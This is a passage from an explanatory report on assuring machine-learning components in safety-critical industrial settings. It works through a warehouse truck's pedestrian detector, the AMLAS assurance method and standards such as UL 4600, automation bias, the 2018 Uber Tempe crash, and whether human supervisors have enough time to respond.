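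For more complicated equipment, engineers can use a barrier function to work out the region from which recovery is still possible. For the truck, this function could be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, and the brake must come on before this difference falls below zero. ISO/IEC note that such regions are typically conservative. They also warn that simple limits can be so tight that the network behaves like the limiter, so the company gains nothing from using the network. If ENEOS's fixed limits had allowed only the settings that operators already used, the program could have saved hardly any steam.

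### A design for fuelling ships with hydrogen

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies this kind of separation to ships refuelling with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can burn when it makes up between 4 and 75 percent of the air, so the safe region is below 4 percent. Sensors measure the concentration in the space where the fuel line meets the ship's tank. If it reaches 4 percent, a conventional controller closes the valves and stops the pumps, whatever the AI has predicted.

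The AI gives operators a chance to act earlier. Small neural networks estimate how fast the gas is leaking from the first sensor readings. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then forecasts how the cloud will spread and how uncertain the forecast is. This takes seconds, while a detailed physical simulation takes hours. The forecast could help operators avoid an emergency shutdown, which is costly and disruptive. In tests, the average error in the forecast concentration was less than twice the precision of the sensors. But the data came from hydrogen releases in a rectangular channel, because the researchers knew of no open data from a ship's tank connection space.

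Flehmig and colleagues put their AI at usage level D because, they argue, it cannot interfere with the shutdown. ISO/IEC's example suggests level C. Operators who act on good forecasts will reduce how often the shutdown system has to act, but a bad forecast that reassures them may increase it. At level C, the models would have to meet additional requirements and could not keep learning in use. Flehmig and colleagues count the absence of these constraints as an advantage of level D.

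The forecast and the shutdown also use the same sensor readings, so both can be wrong together even though the AI can't disable the shutdown. If a sensor reads too low, operators may see a reassuring forecast while the shutdown fails to act.

The shutdown also has a timing problem similar to the truck's. Valves take time to close, and by the time a sensor reads 4 percent, the gas between two sensors may already be flammable. On a real ship, the shutdown would presumably have to start at a lower concentration.

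### When the scanner and the network miss the same person

The company might hope that two imperfect detectors will meet a target that neither can meet alone. Suppose the network misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and the scanner misses 1 in 1,000, and either can trigger the brake. (These figures are for illustration, and a good safety scanner should do better.) If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same person is:

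1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

The target allows 1 in 10,000, so the pair would be ten times better than it needs to be.

Now suppose that 5 percent of the network's misses have a cause that also blinds the scanner. On a winter morning, for example, fog might drift in through an open loading door. The chance that both miss a person for this reason is:

1/100 × 5/100 = 5/10,000

The network's other misses add less than 1 in 100,000, which hardly changes the result. The pair now misses about fifty times as many people as first calculated, and five times as many as the target allows.

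To meet the target, no more than about 1 percent of the network's misses can have a cause that also makes the scanner miss. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300 network misses in which the scanner detected the person every time. If the network misses one person in every 100 encounters, collecting 300 misses takes about 30,000 encounters, as many as testing the whole brake. The company can save time by searching recorded video for people the network missed and recreating those scenes, including any fog, in front of the scanner with a dummy.

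The same problem arises on railways. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, studied freight trains with no driver or other staff on board. They set a limit of one undetected obstacle in 10 million hours, which corresponds to SIL 3, and concluded from published performance data that a single neural network could not meet it. Their design pairs a network with conventional image-processing software. If either reports an obstacle, the system treats the track as blocked. Three such pairs feed a further voting stage.

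Gleirscher and colleagues calculated that this design could meet the limit at speeds up to 120 km/h, even with cameras as the only sensors. The result depends on the two channels in each pair, and the three pairs, failing independently. The researchers say engineers must check the channels' independence with a statistical test, and they propose one. They list fog, snow and sandstorms among the causes of undetected sensor faults, and these could affect every camera on the train at once. They suggest adding radar and laser sensors to reduce the risk further.

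ISO/IEC recommend making redundant AI components different from one another, for example by using separate teams, training data, hardware or sensors. Engineers should choose among these based on which shared cause of failure worries them. Separate training data might help if both networks fail to recognise a dark coat, but it would not help if fog blocks the view of both cameras.

The calculation also affects the network's usage level. If the scanner meets the target alone, the network's misses do not matter to the safety case, and the network can stay at level C. If the company has to count the network's 1 in 100 figure to reach the target, the network is again part of the safety function, at level A1, even if the supplier describes it as an extra.

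### Needless stops and lost output

A scanner measures distance but cannot distinguish a person from a loose strap of packaging, so it stops the truck for both. If each truck stops needlessly once an hour and loses 30 seconds each time, the fleet loses about 3,300 hours a year, which is nearly the annual working time of two trucks.

Driving slowly could cost much more. Suppose a fifth of each route is near the ends of racks, where the trucks have to slow from 2 metres per second to 1. A 100-metre journey then takes 60 seconds instead of 50. If the trucks did nothing but drive, the company would need 240 of them to do the work of 200. If either of two detectors can stop a truck, the truck will stop for the false alarms of both.

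A good network can recover some of this loss. If it detects people early and slows the truck or steers around them, the scanner will seldom need to act. The company should record every time the scanner does act, and whether the network had detected anything. These records would give the company evidence about the network's misses with little extra work.

Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Warehouse Safety* argues that forklift drivers stop reacting urgently to alarms that keep sounding when there is no real danger.

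Even good protection works only if people use it as intended. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant. Unhooking the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it, and the robot's arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know that opening the fence would turn the robot off.

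### Whether AI should ever be responsible for safety

The EHS Today article argues that AI can plan routes and steer around congestion in a warehouse but should never decide whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker. Its main reason is that nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation, so such a system has no true fail-safe. The article recommends a separate safety layer with "defined, verifiable logic" that works even when the navigation system is wrong about its surroundings.

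The article also compares the risk to a chatbot's invented answers, with a 3,000-pound vehicle in place of the chatbot. The comparison is loose because a pedestrian detector labels images rather than writing text. But a detector can also assign high confidence to a wrong label, so the argument for a separate safety layer still holds.

This is a sensible default for collisions in a warehouse, because a scanner can directly measure whether something is in the truck's way. The rule is less convincing for hazards that no simple sensor can recognise. Many safety scanners measure in a single flat plane close to the floor, so they can miss a load sticking out of a rack at chest height. Flehmig and colleagues make the related point that a conventional controller may be unable to interpret images reliably.

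National Law Review's *Implementing AI as a Safety Program Ally in Manufacturing Settings* gives the example of a camera that detects a worker entering a press area without safety glasses. A light barrier could detect the worker but not the missing glasses. If the plant refused to use a trained system here, it would have to rely on supervisors, who are not always watching the press.

Safety does not have to depend on a network that only adds a warning, since the plant still has its older precautions if the network fails. However, the National Law Review article warns that safety habits can slip when employees assume the system will catch any problem. Trained systems also have blind spots. DHL notes that computer vision struggles with glass, other transparent materials and shiny surfaces.

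An example from EHS Today shows that conventional safety systems have limits too. In 2018 a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. According to the article, the robot worked as designed, but the safety system took no account of what it was carrying. A scanner that measures distance could not have helped. A neural network might have recognised the can, but so might a fixed rule linked to the stock list, if someone had thought of the hazard beforehand. The article recommends assessing the risks at each site before the robots arrive.

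Sometimes a company can change the site so that a simple sensor is enough. Mint's *Dancing Pods, Dodging Forklifts* describes an Amazon warehouse where self-driving units carry about 45,000 sets of shelves. Most of the 3,000 employees are not allowed to enter the area where the units move. The few specialists allowed in wear vests with a radio link that helps direct the units around them, so a machine does not have to recognise a person in an image. The method fails if someone walks in without a vest, and it would not work on a public road, where a driverless car has to recognise anyone who is there.

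The company in the example can use scanners to prevent most collisions and use the network to slow the trucks early. If it also wants the trucks to avoid hazards that the scanners cannot detect, such as loads above the beam, it should first look for another simple sensor or a change to the racks. If neither works, the network has to perform the safety function, and the company needs separate evidence that the network is safe enough.

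## Arguing that the network itself is safe enough

If a worker leans out of a rack above the scanner's beam, only the neural network can trigger the truck's brake, so the company has to show that the network is good enough at finding people. Engineers usually do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many call it a safety case when it deals only with safety.

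In 2020 Putzer and Wozniak saw no generally accepted way to ensure that AI-driven systems are trustworthy. They partly blamed developers who built such systems ad hoc, which made it hard to put together a structured argument afterwards. In 2021 *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, set out a detailed method.

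### A case for the pedestrian detector

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For the trucks, the top claim could be that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians within the operating limits. The evidence could be 30,000 staged encounters without a miss. The argument would be that the rule of three supports the claim, provided the staged encounters resemble real ones. A critic could accept the evidence and still reject the argument, for instance if the company used only upright dummies.

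The top claim also depends on other claims, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The target is strict enough | Risk assessment, with records of encounters and injuries | More than 1 in 20 missed pedestrians are badly hurt |
| The training images cover the people and aisles the trucks will meet | Number of images for each posture, type of clothing and kind of lighting | No image shows a crouching worker |
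| The network works on images its developers have never seen | Results from a separate team's test set | The developers had seen similar images |
| The truck brakes in time after a detection | Trials with dummies | The floor was dry |
| The truck slows or stops outside its operating limits | Trials with the lights dimmed | Dust later covers the light sensor |

The company needs all five, so a thousand more braking trials would not make up for a missing posture in the images.

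A real safety case is much longer. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake for a simulated car. The case contains 34 items, including data sets, test results and written arguments. SMIRK works only on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian.

### AMLAS from scope to data

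AMLAS has six stages, which engineers follow while the network is being developed and repeat when they find problems. It mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before delivery, like the one on the trucks. At each stage the engineers produce evidence and fit it into a ready-made pattern of argument.

The argument begins with its scope, the safety requirements that the network has to meet. The evidence includes the whole system's safety requirements and descriptions of the machine and the place where it will work. Hawkins and colleagues let engineers set weaker requirements for the network if other equipment or a person can make up for its mistakes. Those requirements may be too weak if the person has no time to act. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the car's driver could brake. A company that copied this rating for a driverless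 truck would set its network's requirements too low, because there would be no driver to brake.

Next, engineers turn "find pedestrians" into requirements they can measure. AMLAS calls for requirements on performance, such as the share of people detected, and on robustness, meaning performance under varying conditions. Borg and colleagues required SMIRK to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 percent accuracy and to miss no more than 7 percent of them within 50 metres. In 99 percent of five-image sequences, it was allowed to miss any given pedestrian in at most one image.

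A detector could meet all three requirements and still be dangerous. For example, one that never recognised 1 person in 100, but recognised everyone else in every image, would pass. In the warehouse it would miss 100 times as many people as the target allows. Borg and colleagues also required SMIRK to identify people whatever their appearance, which such a detector might fail to do, but they set no number for this. The 93 percent comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues confirmed in tests that it was workable for SMIRK, but a workable figure may have no connection with the number of injuries a company will tolerate.

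At the data stage, engineers specify what the images must contain and then check the images against that specification. Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the data are complete, balanced, accurately labelled and relevant to the place where the network will be used. Their road-sign example has 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations.

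The trucks would need a similar count. Five postures, four kinds of lighting, six kinds of clothing and five degrees of concealment behind racks make 600 combinations. If the company spreads 30,000 test images evenly, each combination gets 50. By the rule of three, 50 different images without a miss support an upper bound no lower than about 6 percent on the miss rate for that combination. The company would need 180,000 images to get every bound down to 1 percent.

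A large data set can therefore contain few crouching workers, or none. Borg and colleagues explicitly limited SMIRK to people in upright poses. They also took their pedestrian types from the simulator's catalogue, which had boys but no girls and only male road workers. Labels can mislead too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which three specialists labelled the images first by majority vote and later by discussing their disagreements. The same model's measured errors were 30 percent lower against the second set of labels.

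### AMLAS from training to deployment

During training, developers keep a log of their choices and test candidate networks on images that were not used for training. The best score may partly reflect luck. Suppose that 50 candidates each miss 1 percent of people and that their errors are independent. In a test on 1,000 images of people, each should miss about 10, but the luckiest will probably miss 4 or fewer. The developers would then choose a network whose measured miss rate is less than half its true rate.

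A team also has to choose how to score the candidate networks. One network may miss fewer people, while another causes fewer stops for shadows. Borg and colleagues found that the scoring formula settles such trade-offs, so the team should agree on it before comparing results.

Verification is a second test, on data that the developers have never seen. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect this data to look for realistic ways to make the network fail. The National Academies committee wants a separate team to write its own data requirements and collect its own data. But if that team shows the developers an image in which the network missed something, the developers can train the network to pass that image without fixing the broader weakness, so passing the same test set afterwards is weak evidence of safety.

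In the deployment stage, engineers install the network in the machine and test the two together. They also predict the network's likely errors and check that the machine can cope with them. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car whose detector is 80 percent accurate uses the majority result from several images. On a truck with ten images a second, a vote over five images could take half of the one second available for braking. The vote would also not help if the network missed a crouching worker in every image.

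A company can also run the network in "shadow" mode, where it makes decisions but cannot carry them out. The warehouse company could install the detector on its older trucks and compare the detector's output with the drivers' braking. This would provide real encounters at little added risk, but drivers also brake for other reasons, and someone would have to identify those cases.

### Average results and rare cases

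In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, who chaired the committee, says that people in machine learning may be satisfied with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while people who build safety-critical systems would like about one error in a billion. The truck's target is much less strict than one in a billion, but a detector that found 97 percent of pedestrians would still miss 300 times as many as the target allows.

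According to a National Academies committee, the usual training methods reduce a network's average error, partly by allowing more errors in rare cases. But safety engineers care about how much harm each error could do. A network's average can improve when it gets slightly better at detecting people who walk upright, even if it gets much worse at detecting people who kneel. The committee suggests dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, setting an accuracy target for each, and collecting enough data to meet it.

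The two fields also treat uncertainty differently. Safety engineers traditionally try to remove it, but a network that interprets images will always have some. The committee therefore wants machines to act more cautiously when uncertainty is high, for instance by slowing down as they approach an object they cannot identify. This requires the network's confidence to be accurate, so that it is right in 99 percent of the cases where it reports 99 percent confidence.

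### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The National Academies list three causes of distribution shift. The training data may not cover all the operating conditions. Developers may have trained the network on simulated images that differ from real ones. Or the mix of situations may change, so that a rare case becomes common.

The third cause can affect the trucks even if nothing new appears. Suppose the network misses 1 in 150 crouching workers and 1 in 50,000 other people. If 1 percent of pedestrians are crouching, it misses about 0.9 in 10,000 overall and meets the target. During stocktaking, 5 percent might be crouching, and the network would then miss about 3.5 in 10,000. A novelty detector would probably not raise an alarm, because crouching workers appeared in its training data.

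Novelty detectors are more useful for the other two causes. SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress familiar images and then rebuild them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy is a warning.

Such detectors have blind spots because networks learn to represent only what they need for their training task. If everyone in the training images wore a hard hat, the network may have learned nothing about bare heads and may not treat a bareheaded visitor as new. Training on more varied images helps, but the committee sees no guarantee that the images will include every variation that matters. False alarms are also a problem. At ten images a second, even one false alarm in 36,000 images gives each truck a false alarm every hour.

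How a system responds to an unfamiliar image matters as much as how it detects one. SMIRK does not brake for images it flags as unfamiliar, because its designers wanted to prevent needless emergency braking and the car has a driver. A driverless truck with the same design could fail to brake for a person in unfamiliar clothing, so it should slow down when it flags an image.

### Proofs about small changes

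Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. For an image network, the property is usually that no small change to a particular picture can alter the network's answer. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, engineers might try to prove that the network still detects the person in the picture when every pixel changes by up to 0.06.

In a common type of network, each neuron (a small unit of calculation) passes on a positive number but turns a negative one into zero. The proof program works out the range of numbers each neuron could receive if the picture changed within the limit. If the ranges are too wide to give a conclusive answer, the program picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and examines each case separately. Twenty such splits can produce about a million cases, and forty about a trillion.

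The method works best on small networks. Hawkins and colleagues cite a proof that a collision avoidance system for drones gives no inconsistent alerts. The system's networks have only a few hundred neurons each and take in a handful of measurements rather than images.

For images, a National Academies committee found in a 2025 study that researchers mostly test these methods on small data sets, such as MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels square) and TinyImageNet (pictures 64 pixels square). SMIRK's camera images are 752 by 480 pixels, about 88 times as many pixels as a TinyImageNet picture. Even medium-sized networks are difficult for these methods, which the committee judged "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. The study relies on a 2023 competition, so newer programs may handle somewhat larger networks.

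The proofs also cover the wrong changes, and a larger network would not solve that problem. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user can learn little about how a network handles rain from a proof that limits the change in each pixel to 0.06. The proof also does not show that the network's original answer was right. A network that misses a crouching worker in one picture, and in every slightly altered version of it, still counts as stable. The committee sees promise in training a second network to imitate realistic changes such as bad weather, and then proving that the first can cope with them. That proof would apply to real conditions only as far as the imitation was accurate.

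### Searching simulated scenes for failures

Engineers can also look for failures in a simulator. For the trucks, they would choose which features of a scene can vary, such as a person's position, speed and posture, the lighting, and the truck's load. A search program runs some scenes, measures how close the truck came to hitting the person in each, and then tries variations on the most dangerous ones. Six features with ten settings each give a million possible scenes. At ten seconds a scene, one computer would need about 116 days to run them all, but a good search might find a collision within a few thousand scenes.

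The simulation includes the whole truck, so engineers can find failures that a test on separate images would miss. For instance, the network may detect a person correctly but too late for the brake to prevent a collision.

Another method, DeepXplore, alters images to find ones on which several similar networks disagree. Nobody has to label the correct answers first, which saves manual work. But if all the networks miss a crouching worker, they agree, and the method doesn't detect the error.

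A search cannot provide a failure rate by itself because it is designed to favour hard scenes. If it finds 12 collisions in 5,000 runs, working out how often the trucks will hit someone also requires knowing how often such scenes occur in the warehouse. A search that finds no collisions is even harder to interpret, since it may have missed the scenes that cause them.

Simulators also leave things out. Hawkins and colleagues mention reflections that interfere with laser sensors, and changes in friction as parts wear. Borg and colleagues found that simulated training data had especially limited examples of things other than pedestrians. If a simulated warehouse has no coats on hooks, engineers cannot learn from it that the truck brakes for them. Engineers should therefore treat the search as a way to find scenes worth recreating with a dummy on a real floor.

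### What EASA, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 require

The concept paper from EASA, the European aviation regulator, concentrates on how developers train and test a network. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls it the agency's first usable guidance for "Level 1" applications, in which a system assists a person. Developers must define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep the test data separate. They must also estimate how well the network's results will carry over to new data.

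Under ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, developers start with the vehicle's hazards and trace them to safety requirements for the AI, and then to the data, design and tests. They also have to write an assurance argument that connects all of these.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the whole machine. According to the National Academies, developers following it build a detailed, evolving set of safety cases that address design decisions, risks, tests and precautions, with evidence and reasoning for every claim. The standard also requires independent assessment, and measurements in service to check whether the claims still hold.

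Suppose the truck maker forgot about crouching workers. Under EASA's approach, someone should find the gap when comparing the data with the operating conditions. Under ISO/PAS 8800, it should show up as a hazard without a matching requirement. An assessor using UL 4600 might find either gap, and could also ask how the company would learn of the mistake once the trucks were in use. All three approaches still depend on somebody thinking of crouching workers.

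Like EN 18286, none of the three documents sets a maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector.

### Cases written after the decision

The company that writes an assurance case usually wants to use the machine, and may already have bought the trucks and told its customers when the trucks will start running. Its engineers can, without stating anything false, choose requirements the network already meets, narrow the operating limits until unfavorable evidence no longer applies, and describe every remaining gap as unimportant.

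AMLAS does not prevent this. Its patterns begin with the claim that the network meets its safety requirements, and engineers then look for evidence to support it. Borg and colleagues deliberately chose ideal driving conditions so that they could demonstrate a complete safety case. That was reasonable for research, and they warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. A company under commercial pressure could also choose conditions that make its safety case easier to complete, and be less open about it.

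This has happened with conventional equipment. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the case as paperwork, and missed the danger.

One reply is to have independent people review the case. The National Academies committee suggests that several teams write the requirements separately, since agreement among them is a sign that the requirements are valid. It also proposes boards like those that oversee research on human subjects (National Academies). Such a board would examine the plan before a company deployed the system, and again as the plan changed. Early review is important because a reviewer will find it much harder to refuse after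 the trucks have been delivered. Independence is not enough by itself, though. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had not checked the work properly.

Engineers can also record their doubts in the case. Hawkins and colleagues want assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties stated explicitly throughout the argument. For the trucks, one entry might read: "We have no images of people lying on the floor. Until we do, the trucks stay out of aisles where maintenance crews are working." This gives a reviewer something definite to check, and a manager who wants to open those aisles has to overrule a written doubt. The record will still leave out any problem that nobody has thought of.

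The third reply is to attach measurements, which UL 4600 calls safety performance indicators, to the claims. The warehouse company assumed one encounter per truck every 100 hours. If the trucks' records show one every 50 hours, the same miss rate produces twice as many missed pedestrians, and the company has to reopen the case. It should set the threshold for reopening it before the trucks start work, when nobody has a result to defend. An indicator can show that a case was too optimistic even if every reviewer accepted it. However, staff are already exposed to the trucks by then, so indicators cannot replace a review before the handover.

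### Where engineers have agreed thresholds

An assessor can measure how long a truck takes to stop and reject the truck if that exceeds a calculated limit, but there is no such limit for most of the evidence about a network.

| Step | Agreed threshold |
|---|---|
| Failure rate of the whole safety function | Yes, the range for the SIL chosen in the risk assessment |
| Stopping distance | No universal figure, but engineers can calculate a limit for each site |
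| Statistical confidence | No; 95 percent is customary |
| Share of people missed per image | No |
| Amount and variety of training data | No |
| Choice among candidate networks | No |
| Share of unfamiliar inputs detected | No |
| Size of the pixel changes covered by a proof | No |
| Length and coverage of a scenario search | No |

There is no agreed way to convert the SIL's failure rate into a score on a set of images, partly because the conversion depends on how often each situation occurs and how the truck responds.

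The National Academies committee wants public test sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. If one existed for warehouses, suppliers could at least report results that buyers could compare. Few such sets exist for any safety-critical use, so the company and its supplier will have to agree on their own thresholds, and they should do so before either sees the test results.

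## Giving the remaining human a task people can do

An assurance case often depends on a person as well as a network. It may include the claim that a driver will brake if the detector misses someone, or that an operator will reject a bad valve setting. "A human stays in charge" is also a claim about the design, and a company should test it as it would test a brake. The company needs evidence that the person will notice the problem, understand it and act before it harms anyone.

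### What automation leaves for people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

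Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner tends to overshoot the target and make the process swing around it. After years of watching a screen, an expert may control the plant like a beginner. Takeover is also a bad time to be out of practice, because something has usually gone wrong already.

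Knowledge of the plant fades too. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never get the same practice. The ENEOS operators who spent six months reviewing the program's advice had previously adjusted those valves themselves, which someone hired since then would have had little chance to do.

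People also struggle to monitor a display where little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not do this effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

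When a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check every decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

Her argument draws on earlier studies rather than a new experiment, so a plant cannot use it to predict how quickly its own operators will lose their skills, but it is a reason to measure that loss.

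### Experiments on wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not report it.

Most recent experiments concern advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. The public followed incorrect advice in 9 percent of trials (143 cases), and the cadets in 3.9 percent (20 cases). Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. Adding human approval can therefore make a company's decisions worse if the machine is usually right.

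These percentages may be lower than a plant should expect. The participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that found this reduces over-reliance. An operator who approves a recommendation on a screen usually sees the machine's answer first.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when a correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A screen with one button for "approve" and a long form for "reject" would therefore encourage approval.

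Even a person who reads the advice carefully may add nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants made decisions about defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

However, the review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that much of the reported automation bias could come from participants who had no reason to check the advice. It found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks like those in their own work. An operator who will have to clean up after a spill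 has a reason to check the advice.

Time pressure has mixed effects on how much people rely on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with computers, cites one experiment in which people relied on it more when hurried and another in which they relied on it less. A company can't use the error rate from any of these studies to estimate its own. The studies also provide little evidence about errors of omission, such as a driver failing to notice that the machine has missed a pedestrian.

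### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video.

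| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Changes the classification repeatedly, discarding her earlier path each time | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
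| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over steering at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take control, but she got no warning that she needed to. Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, and Uber relied on the operator in all other cases.

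The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, which had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving.

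The operator was responsible for watching the road, but Uber had to check that its operators could and did. The design also gave her a task that people do badly. She had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB notes that people detect failures less well when a system seldom fails. On monitoring automation, it concludes that "humans are very poor at this task." It also found that Uber had done too little to manage this risk. About five months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators per car to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

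On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the operator that the software was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. At 44 mph, the car would have travelled about 80 metres during a 3-second takeover followed by the hardest braking possible on that road. To stop in time, the operator would have needed an alert about 4 seconds before impact, when the software still classified the pedestrian as a stationary vehicle outside the car's path.

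One takeover by one driver is weak evidence about drivers in general, because takeover times vary widely. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. The design has to allow for drivers who are slow to take over, and an average would hide them.

The Volvo's own conventional emergency braking might have done better than any driver, but Uber had turned it off while its software was in control, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. With the factory system on and no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test with a dummy also showed that the system could avoid the collision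 or greatly reduce the car's speed.

### Time needed and time allowed

To test a claim about human oversight, a company can add up the time a person needs to notice a problem, understand it and act, plus the time the equipment takes to respond. It then compares the total with the time before the hazard causes harm.

In a hypothetical example, a learned controller sets a vessel's outlet valve wrongly, and the liquid level rises by 1 percentage point a minute. An alarm sounds in the control room when the vessel is 80 percent full, which leaves 20 minutes before it overflows. The operator takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 5 to find the cause and 2 to correct the valve, and the level takes another 2 minutes to respond. This adds up to 10 minutes, so the operator can prevent the overflow.

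The margin can shrink. If many alarms sound together and the operator needs 8 minutes to get to this one, the full response takes 17 minutes. If the level rises by 5 points a minute, the vessel overflows after 4 minutes, before the operator can respond. An operator who has no alarm and checks the level every half hour could be too late even in the slow case.

Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If the outlet is partly blocked, the controller might hold the level steady by opening the valve further and further. The alarm would sound only after the valve was fully open, when the operator had fewer ways to recover.

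Operators on manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over within 10 minutes lacks that understanding and so needs a practised response. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown could work where a delay of several minutes was acceptable. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She argued that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

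Suppose the warehouse company puts a driver back on each truck to watch the network and brake if it misses someone. If the truck is moving at 2 metres per second and a person steps out 3 metres ahead and stands still, braking has to start within 1 second. The driver might take 0.5 seconds to see the person, 0.5 to realise that the truck is not braking, and 0.3 to press the pedal, for a total of 1.3 seconds, which is too long.

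On the company's older trucks, the same driver would have started braking after 0.8 seconds, in time to stop, without having to wait half a second to see what a machine would do. So a person who could do the job may be unable to supervise a machine doing it.

At 1 metre per second, the truck needs only 0.25 metres to stop, which leaves the driver 2.75 seconds to react. That is enough for an attentive driver, but not for one who takes 3 seconds, as the Uber operator did after her alert.

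| Situation | Time needed | Time allowed | Can the person prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room, slow rise | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | Yes |
| Control room, slow rise with many alarms | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | Yes, with little margin |
| Control room, fast rise | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | No |
| Attentive truck driver at 2 m/s | 1.3 seconds | 1 second | No |
| Attentive truck driver at 1 m/s | 1.3 seconds | 2.75 seconds | Yes |
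| Distracted truck driver at 1 m/s | 3 seconds | 2.75 seconds | No |

If a hazard leaves a supervisor too little time to respond, their power to approve or veto the machine's actions protects no one and only gives the company someone to blame. The company then has to automate the protection, slow the machine down or change the site.

### Safety documents that nobody checked

People may skip a review even when they have plenty of time for it. A lockout procedure, which tells workers how to cut the power to a machine before repairing it, can wait a day for a reviewer, but a 2026 survey suggests that many procedures written with AI do not get an independent review.

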